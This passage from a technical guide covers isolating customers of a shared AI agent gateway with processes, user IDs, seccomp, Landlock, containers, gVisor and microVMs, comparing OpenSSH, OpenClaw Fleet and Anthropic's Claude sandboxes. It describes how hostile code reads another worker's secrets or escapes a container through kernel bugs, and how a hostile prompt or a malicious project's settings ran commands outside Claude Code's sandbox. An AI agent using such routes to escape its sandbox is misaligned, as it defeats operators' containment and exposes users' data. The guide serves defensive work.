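| Memory protection keys | Hardware blocks closed groups; 16 keys at most | One table | The gateway's | Hidden in memory; not protected in files |
| CHERI | Hardware limits every pointer | One table, unless other software restricts it | The gateway's | Hidden in memory; not protected in files |
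| Separate worker | Own address space | Own table | Can have its own | Only those the worker has |

WebAssembly is the best fit for Bob's invoice program, and an isolate with no host functions would also work. Both also suit tools that convert a document, check a form or filter a list, because each tool takes input and returns output, and the operator can list every function it may call. Memory protection keys are more useful for protecting a few secrets from the gateway's own faulty libraries than for containing a hostile customer.

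Even for these tools, running the module inside Bob's own worker is better than running it in a process that holds Alice's tokens. There, the module cannot use Bob's tokens unless the host gives it a way to, and a flaw in the runtime exposes only Bob's tokens.

None of these techniques confines an agent that runs shell commands. A shell is a native program that runs in a new process. The language's checks, the WebAssembly runtime and the rights register apply only to code inside the original process. Bob's shell would run under the gateway's user ID, so it could read both customers' tokens from the configuration file without accessing the gateway's memory.

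A sandbox can block the agent from starting a shell. Some developers then give the model an imitation shell, which interprets a few familiar commands and works on a private set of files. The agent can use it to search or sort text, but not to install packages, compile Bob's repository or run its tests. Those jobs start native programs that make their own requests to the kernel, and only the kernel or something beneath it can block those requests.

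## Splitting one agent process into several

Alice, Bob and the public inbox each need a separate process, but their messages arrive in one place, and something has to start the right program for each. Network services have long had a similar problem, and they solve it with privilege separation, which divides a program into several processes so that most of its code runs without its most dangerous rights.

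### OpenSSH's monitor and child

OpenSSH is the usual program for logging in to a Unix-like machine over a network. Its server needs root privileges throughout a connection, for example to sign with the private key that proves the machine's identity. It also reads complicated input from anyone who connects. When one process did both jobs, a bug in the code that read the input could give a stranger control of the machine.

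In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the server into a privileged monitor process and an unprivileged child process for each connection. The monitor creates the child, which handles all the connection's network traffic. The child has an otherwise unused user ID and sees an empty directory as its whole filesystem. When an operation requires root's rights, the child sends a request to the monitor over a socket, and the monitor checks the request before carrying it out.

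The monitor accepts only the requests listed in a short table, and which of them are valid changes as the login proceeds. At first, the child can request only some numbers for the key exchange and one signature. It must then ask whether a user name is valid before it can ask the monitor to check a password or key. If the child sends a request that isn't valid at that point, the monitor shuts down.

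The child never receives the private key. It sends the monitor a value to sign and gets the signature back, so a stranger who took over the child could not copy the key and impersonate the machine later. When a user needs a terminal, the monitor opens it and passes the child a file descriptor for it.

After a successful login, the child needs to run under the user's ID, but an unprivileged process cannot switch to another user's ID. The child therefore packs the state of the connection, passes it to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new child under the right ID. Only the new child unpacks the state, so corrupt data cannot harm the monitor.

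After the split, 67.7% of the server's code, including the libraries it uses, ran without privilege (17,589 lines), and 32.3% still ran with it (8,391 lines). For OpenSSH's own code, the shares were 75% and 25%. Provos and colleagues estimate that two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra rights, assuming bugs are spread fairly evenly through the code.

The split changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. Logging in without compression took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the variation between measurements. Copying a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989.

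The researchers also checked five known security bugs, and the split would have contained all of them. One was in a compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Two could be exploited only after logging in, and with the split they would have given an attacker only the logged-in user's rights. But a hostile child process can still open network connections or use up the machine's resources unless the operator restricts it further, and a bug in how the monitor handles requests could still give an attacker root's rights.

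### Why forking is not enough

In the 2003 design, the monitor created its child with `fork`, so the child started with a copy of the monitor's memory. A worker forked for Bob from the shared gateway would likewise start with a copy of Alice's tokens.

*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) calls `fork` insecure because the child inherits everything by default, and the programmer has to remember to remove whatever it should not have. A Linux program can mark areas of memory that the kernel will fill with zeros in a forked child (*fork(2)*, Linux man-pages), but this works only if the programmer knows every place where a secret might be.

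Forking also weakens address randomisation, in which the kernel puts the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses each time the program starts. Forked children that don't execute a new program all have their parent's layout, so an attacker who discovers the addresses in one knows them for the others. Executing a new program with `execve` gives a child a new layout.

OpenSSH has since moved from forking alone to executing separate programs. Miller announced in *Splitting sshd* (May 2024) that a small listener would wait for connections and execute a program, `sshd-session`, for each one. The eventual aim was to put all privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code. Version 10.0, released in April 2025, moved user authentication into a third program, `sshd-auth`, which `sshd-session` executes only for the login.

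The code that strangers can reach before logging in now has "an entirely disjoint address space" from the code for the rest of the connection (OpenSSH, 2025). Previously, it ran in a child process whose own memory began as a copy of its parent's. The new process starts with only the login program and whatever `sshd-session` deliberately sends it. The change also saves a little memory, because the login code doesn't stay loaded after the user logs in.

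Separate programs can end up running different versions after an upgrade. After the first split, a user on an Arch Linux (2024) mailing list reported that an upgraded server logged `sshd: -R not supported here` because the old listener was still running and tried to start the new program in the old way. OpenBSD (2024), whose developers maintain OpenSSH, had warned that people who did not restart the listener might lock themselves out. An operator who splits a gateway should restart all its parts after an upgrade.

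Some agents already run as separate processes. In Quine, Ke's system, an agent that needs help starts the same program again with a new task. In one trial, an agent that had to search 1,000 files started ten helpers, some of which started their own, for 36 sessions in total.

Quine's agents cooperate, so they share more than Alice and Bob could accept. A child inherits its parent's environment, all agents share the filesystem by default, and each agent is identified by its process ID, with no separate user ID. Quine passes each agent its task as a command-line argument, which any user can read in the process list on most Linux systems. *Multi-Agent Architecture with Process, Identity, and Namespaced Session Isolation* (Aggarwal, 2026) comes closer to what Alice and Bob need. In its design, each agent is a separate program with its own service account, which has only the rights that agent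 needs.

### Splitting the gateway

The operator replaces the gateway with five processes.

| Process | What it does | User ID | Customer credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Receives messages, identifies senders, delivers answers | Its own | None |
| Launcher | Starts workers | root | Loads none, though root could read them |
| Alice's worker | Runs the agent loop for Alice | Its own | Alice's |
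| Bob's worker | Runs the agent loop for Bob | Its own | Bob's |
| Inbox worker | Summarises enquiries from strangers | Its own | None |

The launcher is separate from the router because starting a process under another user ID requires root's rights, which the router should not have while it reads messages from strangers. Like OpenSSH's monitor, the launcher accepts very few kinds of request, in this case only one, to start the worker for a principal already in its table. Each customer's tokens can be kept in files that only the user ID of that customer's worker can read or, better, in a credential broker, which can also hold the model API key.

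The router does the following:

```
on message m:
    account   = verified_sender(m)     # not a name in the text
    principal = owner_of[account]      # refuse unknown accounts
    if principal has no worker:
        ask launcher to start(principal), wait until it connects
    send m to workers[principal]

on connection c from a worker:
    workers[principal_for_uid[peer_uid(c)]] = c

on answer a from connection c:
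    send a to the customer for peer_uid(c)
```

The launcher does the rest. If any call in the child fails, the child must exit.

```
start(principal):
    uid, gid, home = accounts[principal]
    if fork() == 0:                    # in the child
        connect 0, 1 and 2 to /dev/null and this worker's log
        close_range(3, MAX)
        setgroups([])
        setresgid(gid, gid, gid)
        setresuid(uid, uid, uid)
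        if setresuid(0, 0, 0) succeeds: exit
        chdir(home)
        execve("/opt/agent/worker", ["worker"],
               {"HOME": home, "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin"})
        exit                           # only if execve failed
```

#### 1. Identify the sender

The router uses the account that the chat service or login system has verified. It must not rely on a name in the message or on a field that the sender's software can set. If it does, Bob can change one value in his request and receive Alice's answers, and the logs will show an ordinary request from Alice.

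Display names cause a similar fault, because a second person may choose the name "Alice". The router should also reject messages from unrecognized accounts. If it sends them to a default worker instead, strangers' messages appear in some customer's history.

#### 2. Execute a new program

The code calls `execve` near the end because the earlier calls prepare the process that will run the new program. If a developer leaves it out and calls a worker function after `fork`, everything still appears to work, but the worker's memory contains data that only the launcher should have. The mistake is visible in the process list, where the worker has the launcher's program name.

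Forking from a program with several threads can make the worker hang. The worker gets a copy of only the thread that called `fork`, but it also gets a copy of every lock in its current state. If another thread was allocating memory at that moment, the worker may wait forever for a lock that no thread will release. Some workers then hang before writing their first log line, most often when the system is busy. The launcher avoids this by having a single thread.

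The launcher's small size also helps. Baumann and colleagues report that large Node.js programs can stall for seconds while forking. They want operating systems to abandon `fork`, but accept that it is convenient for a small single-threaded program that needs close control over how its children start. They recommend alternatives such as `posix_spawn`, which creates a process and starts a new program in one call. In their test, it took about 0.5 milliseconds regardless of the parent's memory use.

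#### 3. Pass a cleared environment

The worker gets only the environment variables listed in the last argument to `execve`. If the launcher passes its own environment instead, Bob can see the launcher's settings by running `env` in his shell.

A list that is too short can also break programs. Without `PATH`, for example, they may not find the commands they need. Adding the missing variable by name fixes this, but developers in a hurry sometimes restore the whole environment, including the secrets.

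#### 4. Close the remaining descriptors

The Linux man-pages' *close_range(2)* recommends closing all file descriptors from 3 upwards before executing a program, which takes a single call on Linux 5.9 and later. Descriptors 0, 1 and 2 are the worker's standard input, output and error streams. They need replacing because the launcher's error stream may go to a log shared by all the customers.

If the launcher skips this step, Bob's worker inherits the launcher's socket to the router. Hostile code in the worker could then intercept requests meant for the launcher and forge its replies. Even without an attack, if the launcher crashes, the router keeps waiting for it because the worker still has the launcher's end of the socket open.

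#### 5. Drop the groups, then the user ID

Supplementary groups are extra groups that give a process access to files. According to the Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)*, executing a new program leaves them unchanged. The launcher's child has to remove them with `setgroups` before it gives up root's user ID, because afterwards it lacks permission. If it gives up the ID first, `setgroups` fails. If the code also ignores the error, the worker starts normally but keeps the launcher's groups, which running `id` in Bob's shell will show.

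`setresuid` changes the real, effective and saved user IDs together. If the child changed only the effective ID, its real ID would still be root's after `execve`, and the worker could switch back. The child therefore tries to become root again and exits if it succeeds.

Programs have often failed to check whether such calls worked. On Linux 2.6 to 3.0, changing the user ID could fail if the new user already had too many processes. Some programs ignored the failure and continued as root. Since Linux 3.1, the change succeeds and a later `execve` fails with the error `EAGAIN`. If Alice's worker won't start and the log contains this error, she probably has too many processes running.

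Workers for different customers should not share an unprivileged user ID. OpenSSH's child processes were safe from one another because the operating system let only root inspect a process that had given up root's ID. On Linux, starting a new program with `execve` normally removes the equivalent protection, so two workers with the same ID may be able to read each other's memory.

#### 6. Let the kernel identify the worker

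Once started, the worker connects to the router through a Unix socket, which links processes on the same machine. The router then gets the worker's user ID from the kernel using the socket option `SO_PEERCRED`, so a worker running under Bob's user ID cannot pass as Alice's, whatever its messages contain.

The option reports the user ID that the process had when it called `connect`, `listen` or `socketpair`, according to the Linux man-pages' *UNIX(7)* (2026). If the launcher, running as root, created a connected pair of sockets for each worker and gave the worker one end, every worker would appear to be root. The router would then reject them all, and a developer might be tempted to remove the check.

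The same thing can happen in the other direction. Colomar (2023), in *Re: UNIX(7)*, forwarded a report from the developer Alexey Tikhonov about a process that started listening as root and then switched to an ordinary user ID. When another process later connected and checked the listener's user ID, Linux reported root. If workers check the router's identity this way, the router must switch to its own user ID before it calls `listen`.

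Linux also offers abstract sockets, which have no file, so file permissions do not apply to them. A process with any user ID may be able to connect, which makes the router's check essential.

#### 7. Pass only the descriptors the worker needs

Suppose Alice attaches a contract to her message and the router saves it in a file that her worker's user ID has no permission to open. The router can open the file and send the descriptor over the socket in a special message. The kernel then adds a descriptor for the same open file to the worker's descriptor table, usually under a different number. The worker can read the contract but gains no access to the router's other files.

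If the router opened the file for writing, Alice's worker can also change the contract through the descriptor. The router should therefore reopen the file as read-only and pass the new descriptor instead.

The worker also has to reserve enough space for the descriptors it receives. Otherwise the kernel closes the extra ones and sets the `MSG_CTRUNC` flag. A worker that doesn't check the flag may get Alice's message with only two of her three attachments and no other sign of an error.

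### The router still relies on a label

The router's `owner_of` table consists of labels. If an entry is wrong, the router sends Alice's request to Bob's worker, and the kernel does not block it.

Suppose Alice asks for her latest invoice and the router mistakenly sends her request to Bob's worker, which searches Bob's mail. The router addresses answers by the worker's user ID, so the result goes to Bob. This leaks Alice's question but not Bob's mail. If the router instead returned answers to the chat the request came from, Alice would get Bob's invoice.

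Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, has the same weakness despite a stronger boundary between sessions. It runs each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor time, memory and files. When the session ends, the service shuts down the microVM and clears its memory. But AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that "AgentCore does not enforce session-to-user mappings" and leaves the customer's software to enforce them. If that software sends Bob's request with Alice's session ID, it goes to Alice's microVM, and Bob gets an answer based on her data.

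AWS advises customers to take the user's identity from the authenticated caller and never from a value the caller can choose. For production, it recommends having AgentCore check a signed token from the user's login service, including who issued it and whether it has expired. AgentCore can instead accept a user ID as plain text, but it doesn't check that ID with the login service.

Even with the right session, microVMs can share a credential. Any code in a microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, which is the set of AWS permissions the agent runs with. If that role could read both customers' files, Bob's code could read Alice's files without leaving its own microVM. AWS recommends that the role have no more rights than the people who can use the agent.

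An attacker who took over the router would find no customer tokens there, but could read every message passing through it. The attacker could also send Alice's worker an instruction in her name, such as a request to forward her mail, and the worker would carry it out with her token. Workers could guard against this by checking a signed token from each customer's login service, but the attacker could still reuse any signed tokens the router received until they expired.

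The router should therefore contain as little code as possible. It doesn't need a model, tools or plug-ins, and it can pass on attachments without opening them. It should also do simple checks before complicated ones. In version 10.5, for example, OpenSSH (2026) began checking whether a public key's type was allowed before parsing the key, so strangers can reach less of the parsing code.

The OpenSSH team has recently received many security reports based on findings from AI models. Different people sometimes found the same bug independently. The developers think attackers can probably find such bugs too, and now release fixes more often. A small router has fewer places for such bugs, but the operator still has to update it promptly.

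### Reusing workers

Starting a worker may take a second or more if it has to load a large agent program. To save time, a developer might keep a pool of workers and give each new request to whichever is free. The same worker could then serve Alice and, right after her, Bob. GitHub's processes were also serving one user after another when they gave users the wrong cookies.

That worker might still have Alice's token in memory, her connections open and her files in a temporary directory. If a tool ran hostile code during Bob's request, the code could also stay in the worker and read Alice's token when it arrives.

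Step 5 makes this kind of pooling impossible, because a worker that has permanently taken Alice's user ID cannot switch to Bob's. A pool would need either one user ID for all its workers or workers that keep root privileges. A system that passes workers between customers has usually skipped or weakened step 5.

Re-executing the worker program does not make the process safe for Bob either. The process loses its old memory but keeps its environment and can keep its open descriptors. Quine's agents re-execute when a conversation becomes too long for the model, and one did so nine times in a single task. Ke uses the environment and descriptors to let the agent continue its task, but they would be leaks if the process passed from Alice to Bob.

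Alice's worker can keep running between her requests. Before it stops, it can save her conversation in a file that only her user ID can read, and her next worker can load that file. The operator can also avoid delays by starting each customer's worker before the first message arrives. An unassigned spare worker is less attractive because it would have to keep root privileges until it received a user ID.

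Each inbox worker should handle one message and then exit, because the strangers who write to the inbox don't trust one another. If a worker handled several messages, one sender's email could influence the summary of the next email or cause the worker to reveal an earlier one. The workers share a user ID, so the launcher should run them one at a time. Before starting the next worker, it should kill any process still running under that ID and delete the previous worker's files.

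## Setting the kernel's limits on each process

Developers in a hurry may skip the root launcher and start Alice's and Bob's workers under the old gateway's user ID. Linux lets processes with the same user ID inspect and control one another, so the workers are not fully separated, even though each has its own memory and table of open files.

### Two workers under one user ID

This access exists mainly so that programmers can look inside a running program to debug it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes it as a weakness because an attacker who takes over someone's chat program can use it to extract credentials from the same person's browser or SSH sessions.

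Most such requests go through one check, which the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* sets out. It has a READ level for operations that Linux considers less dangerous and an ATTACH level for the rest. At both levels, the kernel refuses a request from one process about another in any of these cases:

- The caller's user ID or group ID doesn't match the target's real, effective and saved IDs.
- The target has turned off its "dumpable" attribute, which also controls crash dumps.
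- The target has privileges that the caller lacks.
- A security module such as Yama objects.

A caller with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` is exempt from the first three. Linux divides root's power into about 40 privileges, including this one. They are called capabilities but have little in common with the capabilities Hardy recommended.

If both workers have the gateway's IDs and the operator has added no other protection, hostile code in Bob's worker can read the environment of Alice's worker from `/proc/<number>/environ`, where `<number>` is her worker's process number. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, this file doesn't reflect changes a program makes after it starts. If Alice's worker reads a token from `MAIL_TOKEN` and then deletes the variable, Bob's worker can still find the token in the file.

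The directory `/proc/<number>/fd` has a link for each file the process has open. Bob's worker can follow a link and open the same file, even if someone has since deleted its name. The kernel still checks the file's permissions (Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fd(5)*), but these normally give the file's owner access.

Reading the environment and following these links require only the READ level. At the ATTACH level, Bob's worker can attach a debugger to Alice's worker or copy its memory with `process_vm_readv`. It can also call `pidfd_getfd`, which duplicates another process's descriptor without that process's cooperation, according to the Linux man-pages' *pidfd_getfd(2)*. Bob's worker could then act as Alice on the mail server, using the descriptor for her mail connection and the encryption keys from her worker's memory.

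Signals have a separate rule. A process may send one to any process with a matching user ID, according to Debian's *kill.2*, so Bob's worker can pause or kill Alice's. Some signals also make a process write a crash dump. If the machine saves dumps where the workers' user ID can read them, Bob's worker can get a copy of her worker's memory without debugging it.

### Yama and the non-dumpable flag

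Yama is an optional part of the kernel that restricts ATTACH requests according to its `ptrace_scope` setting. At 0, it adds no restriction. At 1, the default, a process can attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has named it as a permitted debugger. At 2, the attaching process needs `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. At 3, no process can attach to another, and even root cannot change the setting until the system reboots.

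Yama does not cover READ requests, so even at setting 3, Bob's worker can read the environment of Alice's worker. Settings 1 and 2 also leave a gap when developers add a sandbox that uses a user namespace. A process that creates a user namespace has root-like rights in it over a limited set of resources. Any process outside the namespace with the creator's user ID also has every capability inside it, including `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. If Alice's worker sandboxes itself this way, Bob's worker can attach to it.

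The non-dumpable flag blocks requests at both levels and prevents crash dumps. The SSH key agent uses it to protect the keys it holds. The launcher can't set the flag for a worker, because starting an ordinary program makes the process dumpable again, a rule that Kerrisk (2020) added to the Linux manual. The worker has to set the flag itself before it loads any secrets. Every tool the worker starts is also dumpable, so if Alice's worker passes a token to a tool through the environment, Bob's worker can read it from the tool.

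The table shows what Bob's worker can do to Alice's.

| Action | Same user ID, no Yama | Yama at 1 | Yama at 2 or 3 | Alice's worker non-dumpable | Separate user IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read its starting environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Follow links to its open files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Debug it or copy its memory | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Copy its descriptors | Yes | No | No | No | No |
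| Send it signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open its private files on disk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) describes a flaw in these checks, present since 2016, that let attackers take descriptors from a privileged process as it gave up its rights, despite the non-dumpable flag. In tests reported in Gonzalez's *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026), setting Yama to 2 or 3 stopped the attack. Setting Yama to 2 is therefore worthwhile on a server where nobody needs a debugger, even when every worker has its own user ID.

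### Separate user IDs

Separate user IDs block everything in the table and add almost nothing to start-up time or memory. A separate group ID alone would also make the debugging check fail, but Bob's worker could still send signals to Alice's worker and open her private files.

The operator still relies on the whole kernel and on the permissions of every file on the machine. Bob's worker can read any file that is open to all users, connect to local services and use up the processor or memory. It can also make any system call, including rarely used ones whose code may have bugs.

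### System-call filters and file rules

seccomp lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs before each of its system calls. The process doesn't need root's rights to do this, its children inherit the filter, and none of them can remove it. A filter for Bob's worker could refuse `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` and `pidfd_getfd`, along with calls that an agent never needs.

A filter can check only the system call's number and its raw arguments. When a program opens a file, the argument is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read the name stored there. It therefore can't allow access to Bob's repository while refusing access to `/proc/<number>/environ`. Landlock, another part of the kernel, can do this by letting a process give up access to all files except those under the paths it lists. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports, signals to processes outside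 the sandbox, and abstract sockets, which have no file permissions.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox for commands that an agent runs. It uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that can be written in advance. For decisions that depend on what the program does, the kernel pauses certain system calls and passes them to a supervisor process. Suppose Bob asks his agent to install his repository's packages and run the tests. Installation needs the network but the tests might not, so the supervisor can cut off the network when the test program starts. It can also capture changes to files and discard them afterwards.

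If the supervisor read an argument from the program's memory, approved it and let the original call continue, another thread could change the argument before the kernel read it. For network connections, Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself.

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command and had no measurable effect on the throughput of Redis, a database. Working out the rules is a bigger burden, since a missing permission can break a build in ways that are hard to trace. Sandlock does not run on Linux versions older than 6.12, which is safer than applying weaker rules without warning.

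Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel itself has no exploitable bugs. Their limits on memory and the number of processes are enough for faulty programs, but for hostile ones they recommend control groups (cgroups), the kernel's own limits on the resources a set of processes can use.

### Namespaces and containers

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource, such as the process list, the filesystem or the network. If Bob's worker has its own process list, it has no process ID for Alice's worker, so it can't request access to that worker. A container combines several namespaces with cgroups, usually a seccomp filter, and an image that holds the program and its libraries.

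Containers suit an agent with a shell because Bob can install packages without touching the rest of the machine. But the operator has to build and update the images, and configuration mistakes can undo the separation. For example, a worker that gets access to the socket that controls Docker, the most common container software, can start a new container with the host's files inside it.

All containers on a machine use the same kernel, so hostile code in any of them can attack it. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a bug present in most Linux distributions since 2017. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), it let any local user change four bytes at a time in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. An attacker could use this to become root and escape from a container, so neither containers nor separate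 user IDs would have helped.

The kernel's developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the public announcement followed on 29 April. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* reports that a reliable exploit was on GitHub within 24 hours of the announcement. An operator whose customers can run shell commands would have had less than a day to update or disable the affected code.

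### gVisor

gVisor keeps most system calls away from the host's kernel. It has a program called the Sentry, which acts as the kernel for one container. When Bob's shell makes a system call, the Sentry carries it out in its own code where it can. A second program, the Gofer, handles access to files on the host. The Sentry still needs some help from the host's kernel, but hostile code must first break through the Sentry to make calls of its own choosing.

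*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor as weaker than a virtual machine because the host still handles some calls. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor also runs fewer programs than an ordinary container because it lacks some system calls. Build tools and other programs that depend on unusual details of Linux are the most likely to fail.

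gVisor slows an agent only slightly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents for healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence was 20% to 40% slower. Bob might notice the slower reads when his agent compiles a large repository, but not when it searches his mail.

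### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel. The processor's virtualisation features and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, keep each virtual machine apart from the others. If hostile code in Bob's virtual machine used Copy Fail, it would gain root control of the guest kernel. To reach Alice, it would then need a second flaw, in the monitor, the host's kernel or the processor.

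A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts faster and exposes less code to an attacker. Firecracker is a monitor for microVMs, while Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM. It presents Firecracker's vsock device, a link between guest and host, as an advantage because it lets the host offer only selected channels. A full virtual machine has more simulated devices and can run a complete desktop system, but it starts more slowly and exposes more code to the guest.

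MicroVMs need hardware virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines don't make available to the operator. Each guest also has its own kernel, which takes up memory and has to be updated.

Separate hosts remove the shared kernel, monitor and processor, including the caches that Spectre attacks exploit. The operator pays for one machine per customer, and most of those machines would be idle while the agents wait for the model. Customers still depend on the network between the machines and on whoever administers them.

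### Start-up time and memory

Published start-up times differ by more than a factor of 20 for the same technique, because they cover different parts of start-up. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed only runc, the low-level program that creates a container. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) timed Firecracker until the program inside was ready. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera, timed the complete start of a container.

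| Technique | Wang and Zheng, approximate | *Goldilocks Isolation*, complete container | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp and Landlock (Sandlock) | 6 ms | | |
| Namespaces without an image (bubblewrap) | 30 ms | | |
| Container (Docker) | 300 ms, without root | 570 ms | 52 to 65 ms for runc alone |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 680 ms | |
| Kata Containers | | 1,900 ms | |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 2,400 ms | 94 ms, or 30 ms if configured beforehand |

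Firecracker is faster than Docker in the first column but four times slower in the second, so an operator should time the complete worker before choosing on speed. Start-up time matters most when an agent creates a new sandbox for every command. Alice's worker keeps running between her requests, so even a 2.4-second start-up would rarely delay her.

The inbox needs a new worker for each message. *Nanvix* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system, measured how many requests one server could handle if each started a fresh sandbox. The server handled 4,310 a second with plain processes, 43.1 with Firecracker and 8.62 with gVisor. Even gVisor's rate would allow about 745,000 messages a day, although a real agent program would take longer to load than the tiny test program.

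In the same study, a short HTTP exchange typically took 121 microseconds with a plain process, 240 with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor. All three times are negligible compared with that of a model call.

*TideSand* (2026) found that agents used the processor in bursts but kept their memory between them, so an idle worker still takes up memory. In Nanvix's tests, a gigabyte held 3.5 times as many plain processes as minimal virtual machines. A microVM running Linux used about ten times as much memory as one of Nanvix's own small guests. The test program was only 45 kilobytes, so these ratios mostly reflect the fixed memory overhead of each sandbox and would be much smaller for an agent that needs a lot of memory itself.

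### OpenClaw's fleet

The command `openclaw fleet` sets up the separate gateway containers that OpenClaw prescribes for tenants who distrust each other. Each container, called a cell, has its own credentials and files. Cells share no router, so Alice and Bob would each connect their own chat accounts to their own cells, and no routing table could send Alice's message to Bob's cell. The command is experimental and may change without notice.

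OpenClaw's *Fleet* lists the limits on each cell:

- The container has no Linux capabilities, and a setting called no-new-privileges stops its processes from gaining rights by running special programs.
- By default it can use 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes. Twenty cells could therefore use up to 40 GB.
- Each cell has its own network and accepts connections only from the host itself.
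- Fleet never gives a cell the Docker control socket or the host's own network.

By default, a cell can connect to anything on the internet. Podman, an alternative to Docker, can block this with one option, but Docker users have to write firewall rules. The optional disk limit doesn't cover the directories that hold the customer's data, so Bob could fill the disk that Alice's cell needs.

Fleet also normally runs every cell under the user ID of the operator who started it. The shared ID does no harm inside the containers, where namespaces keep the cells from seeing one another's processes or files. But hostile code that escaped from Bob's container could open Alice's directory on the host, even with no rights beyond that ID. Namespaces are the only barrier between the cells, and separate user IDs would add a second.

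The host's administrators can read everything, including the tokens in each container's settings. OpenClaw states that every tenant must trust the operator and the host, and describes three levels of isolation. The first is the hardened container, for tenants who trust both. For higher-risk workloads, OpenClaw recommends a second level that uses gVisor, Kata Containers or microVMs, which the operator has to configure in Docker or Podman. Fleet's `--runtime` option only chooses between Docker and Podman, so it cannot set this up. The third level, for tenants who do not trust the same operator, is separate virtual machines or physical hosts with separate administrators.

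### Three boundaries at Anthropic

*How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes Anthropic's experience with three products, each of which uses a different boundary. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model can write and run code for anyone who signs up. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. Of the three products, claude.ai is the most like the shared gateway, because Anthropic has to protect customers from one another.

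Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on a developer's computer. At first it asked for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox (bubblewrap on Linux), and permission requests fell by 84%. In the sandbox, commands can read files and write within the project, but have no network access by default.

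This sandbox starts quickly, but a process outside it decides for each command whether to apply it, so a hostile prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. Some attacks also happened before any protection was in place. When a developer opened a malicious project, Claude Code read the project's settings and could run a command from them before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. A worker has the same weakness if it reads settings from Bob's repository before its filters are in place.

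Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge a shell command. It uses a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, while the user's credentials stay outside. In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and the agent could not help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine.

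Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. That holds for Cowork, where the loop serves one person on that person's own computer. But if a gateway ran one loop on the host for both Alice and Bob, the loop's memory would again contain both users' tokens and messages, even if each user had a separate virtual machine for commands.

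The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security monitoring software, which can detect only a single process and not what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software were dependable, and the failures came from parts the company had built itself. In one case, its network filter let an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account because the destination was Anthropic's own service. This suggests using standard isolation software for the shared gateway and focusing review on the router and the launcher.

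### The level for Alice, Bob and the inbox

Alice's and Bob's workers should run in separate microVMs, with a new one for each inbox message. In containers, hostile code in one customer's worker could reach the other customer's mail with a single public exploit for a kernel bug. gVisor would also reduce that risk, but the customers compile and test their own software, which is more likely to run on a microVM's ordinary guest kernel. If the operator's machine can't run microVMs, gVisor is the next choice.

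Memory use is low because there are so few workers. Two long-running guests and one short-lived one, each with Fleet's limit of 2 GB, need at most about 6 GB in total. With 2,000 customers who rarely use their agents, memory would matter much more, and the operator might stop idle workers or use gVisor.

| Process | Boundary | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Process on the host with its own user ID | seccomp, Landlock, non-dumpable |
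| Credential broker | Process on the host with its own user ID | seccomp, Landlock, non-dumpable |
| Launcher | Process on the host, running as root | Accepts one kind of request |
| Alice's worker | MicroVM; its monitor has Alice's user ID | 2 GB, two processors |
| Bob's worker | MicroVM; its monitor has Bob's user ID | 2 GB, two processors |
| Inbox worker | New microVM for each message; its monitor has a third user ID | No shell; network access only to the broker |

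The launcher follows the same steps as before but executes Firecracker instead of the worker program, which now starts inside the guest. It must also give each monitor's user ID access to `/dev/kvm`, the device programs use to create virtual machines. The separate IDs still matter because hostile code that escaped from Bob's guest into its monitor would have only the rights of Bob's ID on the host.

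Firecracker forwards a guest's connection to a Unix socket on the host, so the router can still get the user ID at the other end from the kernel. The router now has to send Alice's worker the contents of her contract instead of a file descriptor, because a descriptor has no meaning to another kernel. Deleting the guest after each inbox message also removes the need to search for files and processes left under the inbox worker's user ID.

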